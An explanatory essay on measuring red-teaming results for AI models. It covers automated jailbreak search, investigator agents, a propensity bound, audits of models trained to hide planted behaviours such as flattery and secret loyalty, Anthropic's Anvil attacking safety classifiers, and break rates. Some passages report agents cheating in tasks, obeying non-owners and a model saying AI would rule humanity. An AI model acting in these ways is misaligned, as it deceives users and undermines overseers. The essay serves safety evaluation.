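Developers red-team frontier models to try to provoke catastrophic failures before release. Each successful attack shows that the model can fail, but testers often report a percentage, such as a 1.4% chance of success per attempt. Readers can interpret that figure only if they know how the testers searched and what they counted.

### Ways of searching for prompts

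A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Mutation methods, which reword a prompt and keep the changes that bring the answer closer to failure, stay close to readable text. Gradient methods, such as the Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm, often produce strings that no user would type. If testers can run only a few trials, they can convert prompts to lists of numbers and use Bayesian optimization to pick the next one.

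These searches tend to return many versions of the same attack. Around 2024, researchers countered this with archives. The tester draws up a grid, say ten types of harm by ten styles of request, and keeps the most effective prompt for each cell. A new prompt competes only with the current one in its cell, so one strong attack can't replace all the others. The share of filled cells measures coverage, but only of the types and styles the tester listed. Methods were also hard to compare because the field had no standard test framework, so *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common one.

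More recent methods train the attacker. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train "investigator" models to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. Ideally, an investigator would write each prompt *x* with probability *p*(*x*)·*f*(*x*)/*P*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the prompt in ordinary use, *f*(*x*) is the chance that it produces the behaviour, and *P* is the overall chance of the behaviour. This is the distribution of prompts that cause failures in ordinary use, and they train the investigators to imitate it. Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage this imitation, because the attacker can earn the full reward by repeating its single best prompt.

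A prompt that elicits bad behaviour may be one that no user will send. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for categories of ordinary queries, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. One model proposes a category, a second writes varied queries that fit it, and a third scores the tested model's answers. A filter steers the search away from queries that openly ask for bad behaviour. One version of the search uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The other repeatedly asks a strong model what the queries with the worst answers so far have in common, then tests related categories.

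Across seven models, both versions found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. In one case, a model asked to predict the future of technology replied that AI would rule humanity. That reply was much more likely when the question was in Chinese and asked for a numbered sequence.

Auditing agents go further and plan whole conversations. The agent forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong with a model, sets up a scenario, plays the user and changes its approach after each reply. Like the adversaries in the Go experiments, it searches for a strategy.

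### The propensity bound

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train investigator models that write realistic prompts for open models such as Llama 4, according to its entry in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that the main difficulty is that rare behaviours give the investigator almost no reward to learn from. Suppose one prompt produces a behaviour once in a billion answers and another once in 10 million. A thousand answers to each will almost certainly contain no example, so both prompts receive no reward, even though the second is 100 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

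Transluce's solution is a second model, the proposal, that shows the behaviour often. For a prompt *x*, let *p*(*y*) be the tested model's probability of writing answer *y*, *q*(*y*) the proposal's probability, and *s*(*y*) the judge's score from 0 to 1. By the importance sampling identity, the tested model's average score *S* is the average of *p*(*y*)·*s*(*y*)/*q*(*y*) over answers from the proposal. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

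ln *S* ≥ average over *q* of [ln *s*(*y*) + ln *p*(*y*) − ln *q*(*y*)].

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. Its first term rewards the proposal for showing the behaviour, and the other two penalize it for answers that the tested model would hardly ever write. With a good proposal for each prompt, the better prompt in the example scores ln 100 (about 4.6) higher, and the investigator can learn from the difference.

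The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the tested model's distribution over failures, the reverse of the divergence that the cross-entropy method minimizes. The bound can therefore withstand a proposal that misses some failures. If the proposal reproduces a tenth of the failures perfectly and misses the rest, the gap is ln 10, and the bound is a tenth of the true value.

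The bound applies to a score, though, not a frequency. With a yes-or-no judge, a single harmless answer from the proposal scores zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Graded scores avoid this, but they change what the tester measures. If every answer scores 0.01, *S* is 1% even though no answer comes close to failing. Transluce describes its bound as covering both how often and how much the answers fit a description. A tester who wants a frequency can use a strict threshold and discard the proposal's harmless answers, as long as the formula uses the probabilities of the answers that remain. Either way, the average needs a margin of error because it comes from a finite sample.

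A high bound is strong evidence that a model has a problem. A low one could mean that the behaviour is rare or that the proposal is poor, and the tester can't tell which from the formula. Training a better proposal can only show that the rate is higher than previously known.

The bound also applies only to a single prompt, which the investigator chose because it scored well, so it guarantees little about deployment if people rarely send that prompt. Categories like those of Rahn and colleagues would give more useful bounds if the tester also knew each category's share of real traffic. If a category makes up one message in 1,000 and the model fails on 5% of those messages, it contributes 50 failures per million messages. A category that makes up one message in a million, with a 90% failure rate, contributes about one, but a search that maximizes the failure rate within a category would pick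 it over the first.

### How many planted faults auditors miss

An audit that finds nothing may have missed a fault. Researchers can measure how often this happens by training known faults into models and checking whether auditors who haven't been told what they are can find them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country.

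The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A judge counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

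| Auditor's tools | Planted behaviours found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from Petri, an automated conversation tester | 30.9% |
| Chat plus the best tool | 58.0% |

The best tool has another model write a varied batch of prompts and returns all the results at once. Even with this tool and ten guesses, the auditor missed 42% of the faults.

The auditor's success rate varied widely around the average. With the best tool, it found about 85% of the behaviours planted through documents but only about 31% of those planted through example conversations. Success also depended on the type of behaviour. With chat alone, the auditor found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. With Petri's summaries, it found them in 37 and 41 runs, so the tool with the worse average was much better at finding one of the two behaviours.

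Repeating an audit helps less than it would if the runs were independent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that identified a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%, about the chance that at least one of four independent attempts would succeed. The agents tended to stick with early hypotheses, and the pooled system also had to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic has used these agents in its audits of models such as Claude 4.

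We can use a detection rate to calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden fault. Suppose that chance is 10% before the audit, for a fault of the kind in AuditBench, and the auditor raises no false alarms. After a clean audit, it is still about 4.5% with the best tool and 6.7% with chat alone.

A current audit might find more than these figures suggest, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is more than a year old and a stronger agent could do better. But the figures probably overstate how often agents would find rare failures. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every planted behaviour was clearly stronger than in the untrained model, and some appeared in ordinary answers. An agent that misses such a behaviour has little chance of finding one that occurs once in a million conversations.

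### Anvil and the human testers

Anthropic could also measure what a search misses by comparing two searches of the same system. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method at least as good as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October. The resulting system, Anvil, runs many Claude agents in parallel, and each adapts its requests to the target's replies.

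The main comparison tested attacks on classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for help with biological weapons. In one round of the bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three, as 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports. Anvil then attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions. Anthropic says it took 24 to 48 hours, beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. The bounty had turned up no jailbreaks for the other four questions largely because the human search was too weak to find them.

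Anvil missed some attack strategies that people found. Anthropic sampled attacks from both people and Anvil and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. Both had used 30 of them, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used 6. Anvil therefore found about 63% of the 48 strategies people used, while people found 83% of the 36 Anvil used. The strategies that only people found were less effective, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil found.

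Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. The same calculation gives 48 × 36/30, or about 58 strategies in total, about four of which neither side found. But it assumes that the two searches are independent. If some strategies are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, the two sides' findings overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the estimate is too low. Anthropic's researchers could also give Anvil starting strategies, which would increase the overlap.

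Another experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. Anthropic used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, and 智东西 gives the results before and after:

| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
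| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in live traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The safeguards seem to have improved almost 80-fold against fixed attacks, but an attacker that adapts needed only about three times as much effort to succeed. The repaired Go programs also improved more against fixed attacks than against adaptive ones. The live figures are the closest to a deployment rate, but they depend on who was attacking at the time, and Anthropic cautions that it made other improvements during the same period. The 0% figure also needs a sample size. If it came from 300 attempts, for example, it would exclude only rates above 1%.

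Anvil breaks more safeguards when it runs on stronger Claude models, so a robustness measurement can go out of date even if the safeguards don't change. Anvil also has tools for probing a classifier's scores that outside attackers may lack, so its results could overstate what those attackers can do.

### What a 1.4% break rate refers to

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for dozens of models on the same private tests. In November 2026, attackers seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt, and a 5.7% chance with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. Astra's rate was therefore about a quarter of Gemini's for chemical weapons and about half for biological weapons.

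Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, so these attack success rates are averages over the attacks that participants happened to invent. Adding 1,000 attacks that never work to a pool of 1,000 would halve every model's rate without making any model safer.

The 1.4% rate understates the worst case, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. At 5.7%, that rises to about 95%. But independence is a strong assumption, since the same 1.4% could mean that 14 attacks in 1,000 always work and the others never do. Repeating a failed attack would then be useless, but anyone who knew one of the 14 would succeed every time. A new attack written for this particular model might also do better than any in the pool.

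The break rate is also not the failure rate in deployment, where very few users ask for chemical weapons. If one message in a million were an attack like those in the pool, a service with 3 billion messages a day and a 1.4% break rate would see about 42 successful attacks a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer, there would be one every two or three days. The test doesn't measure how common attacks are, so it can't show which estimate is closer.

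The success rate per attempt depends heavily on who takes part. Gray Swan's competition figures include 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million messages, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, averaging about 133 breaks each, so more beginners would lower the rate.

Rates of misconduct by agents have the same limitation. Testers call these rates propensities, meaning how readily a model does something harmful when it has the opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute's cheating rates in the last section measure propensity in tasks the institute chose. Gray Swan reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged over 25 scenarios. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average. Whether that model would cheat more in practice than one that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario depends on how often users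 set tasks like that one scenario.

### What a report would have to state

A reader needs to know the input distribution to turn a red-team result into a probability. A published rate could refer to ordinary queries, a fixed pool of attacks or whatever an adaptive attacker tried next. Only a rate for ordinary queries can approximate a deployment rate without further assumptions. The capability tests in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, indicate how much harm could follow if the safeguards failed, but don't measure how often they fail. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, has sections on virology troubleshooting and other biological skills, and a separate part on safeguards such as trust-based access.

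The effort behind a search matters most when the search finds nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no single attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Giving the hours and the criterion makes this more informative than a bare claim of robustness. But the criterion is hard for attackers to meet, since a jailbreak that worked on seven of the eight questions wouldn't count. Hours are also a crude measure of effort because searchers differ in efficiency. Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of hidden reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

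Those request counts aren't failure rates either, partly because of the stopping rule. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, and a tester stops at the first success after *n* attempts and reports a rate of 1/*n*. Early successes inflate the average reported rate to about 6.9 in 1,000. Fixing the number of attempts beforehand removes this bias, but it still doesn't give a failure rate for an adaptive search, because the chance of success changes as the attacker learns.

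Stopping also matters when developers repair a model until it passes. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol retrained a small model whose safety training had been removed. The agent could test its attempts on 338 questions any number of times, and another 337 were held back for the end. On the held-back set, harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 judgments to one. However, the model now refused 7% of harmless requests, which exceeded the five-point limit set for candidates during development and would have gone unnoticed without the held-back questions.

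The figure of 663 judgments also overstates the evidence, because they come from only 221 questions, each graded three times. Even a perfect score on those questions would exclude only failure rates above about one in 74. Both sets came from the same two public collections, so the test can't show how the model would handle a new kind of request.

A report should also include the judge's error rate, because false alarms can outnumber real failures. An attacker trained on the judge's scores may learn to produce false alarms. Results can depend just as much on what counts as a success. Expert teams hired by Anthropic to break its cybersecurity safeguards reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. 智东西 reports that nine of these relied on a helper model with weaker safeguards or none. Anthropic counted only attacks in which the protected model did all the work,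 which leaves two, although a real attacker could use a helper.

Some judgments cannot be made from the transcript alone. Anthropic notes in its rules for the model Fable 5 that breaking into a computer network can be a crime or a legitimate security test, depending on who does it and with whose permission.

Finally, a report should give the detection rate on planted failures, like those in AuditBench, measured with the same team, tools and time. The planted failures should be similar to the feared ones in both kind and rarity. Suppose a team searches for 1,700 hours and finds no jailbreak that works on all eight questions. That is good evidence that none exists if the team found 95% of planted ones in the same time, but weak evidence if it found 40%.

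### Finding faults and deciding on a release

Many red-teamers would say that their job is to find faults so that developers can fix them, not to measure a probability, and that a counterexample is enough for this. *Agents of Chaos* describes how 20 researchers gave AI agents email accounts and control of computers, then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. They documented 11 cases, including agents that obeyed people other than their owners. This count can't be turned into a meaningful failure rate, but developers can work on each case.

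For this purpose, a biased search is better than a representative one, and deep access helps. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company lets government testers try prototypes of its safeguards before release, as well as models without any protection. Developers can also keep making repairs after release. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes monitoring for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, partly because a decade of attempts to make image classifiers resist every attack had made little progress.

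This argument supports red-teaming but only weakly supports releasing a model because of the results. Whoever decides on a release has to judge the faults that remain, and a list of repaired faults doesn't show how many are left. Repairing a fault after an attack is also too late if the first successful attack helps someone make a biological weapon.

Other industries have stricter requirements. Before a company launches a rocket, US rules require an analysis showing that the risk to the public meets set criteria. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *AC 450.115 1B*, says this analysis must account for all known sources of uncertainty and identify the dominant source of each type of risk. Misuse of AI is harder to analyze than falling debris in one respect, because attackers look for weak points. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers"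 for its protections against misuse, because attackers keep adapting.

A developer can still set a standard that red-teaming can test. If it decides beforehand that a behaviour may occur at most once in a million conversations, a valid lower bound of one in 10,000 on the behaviour's rate is enough to stop the release. But no counterexample or lower bound can show that a model meets the limit. Anthropic's goal for Anvil avoided this problem because it required only that the system outperform the bug bounty, and Anthropic itself judged that it had. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects to release rules of this kind more generally, arguing that a company that has to convince only itself can always do so if the release matters enough to it.

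Anthropic tests some of its safety arguments by running its assessments on deliberately misaligned models. In October 2026, it admitted that it had done less of this than it intended. The share of those models that the assessments catch is more useful for a release decision than another assessment that finds no problems in the model being considered for release.
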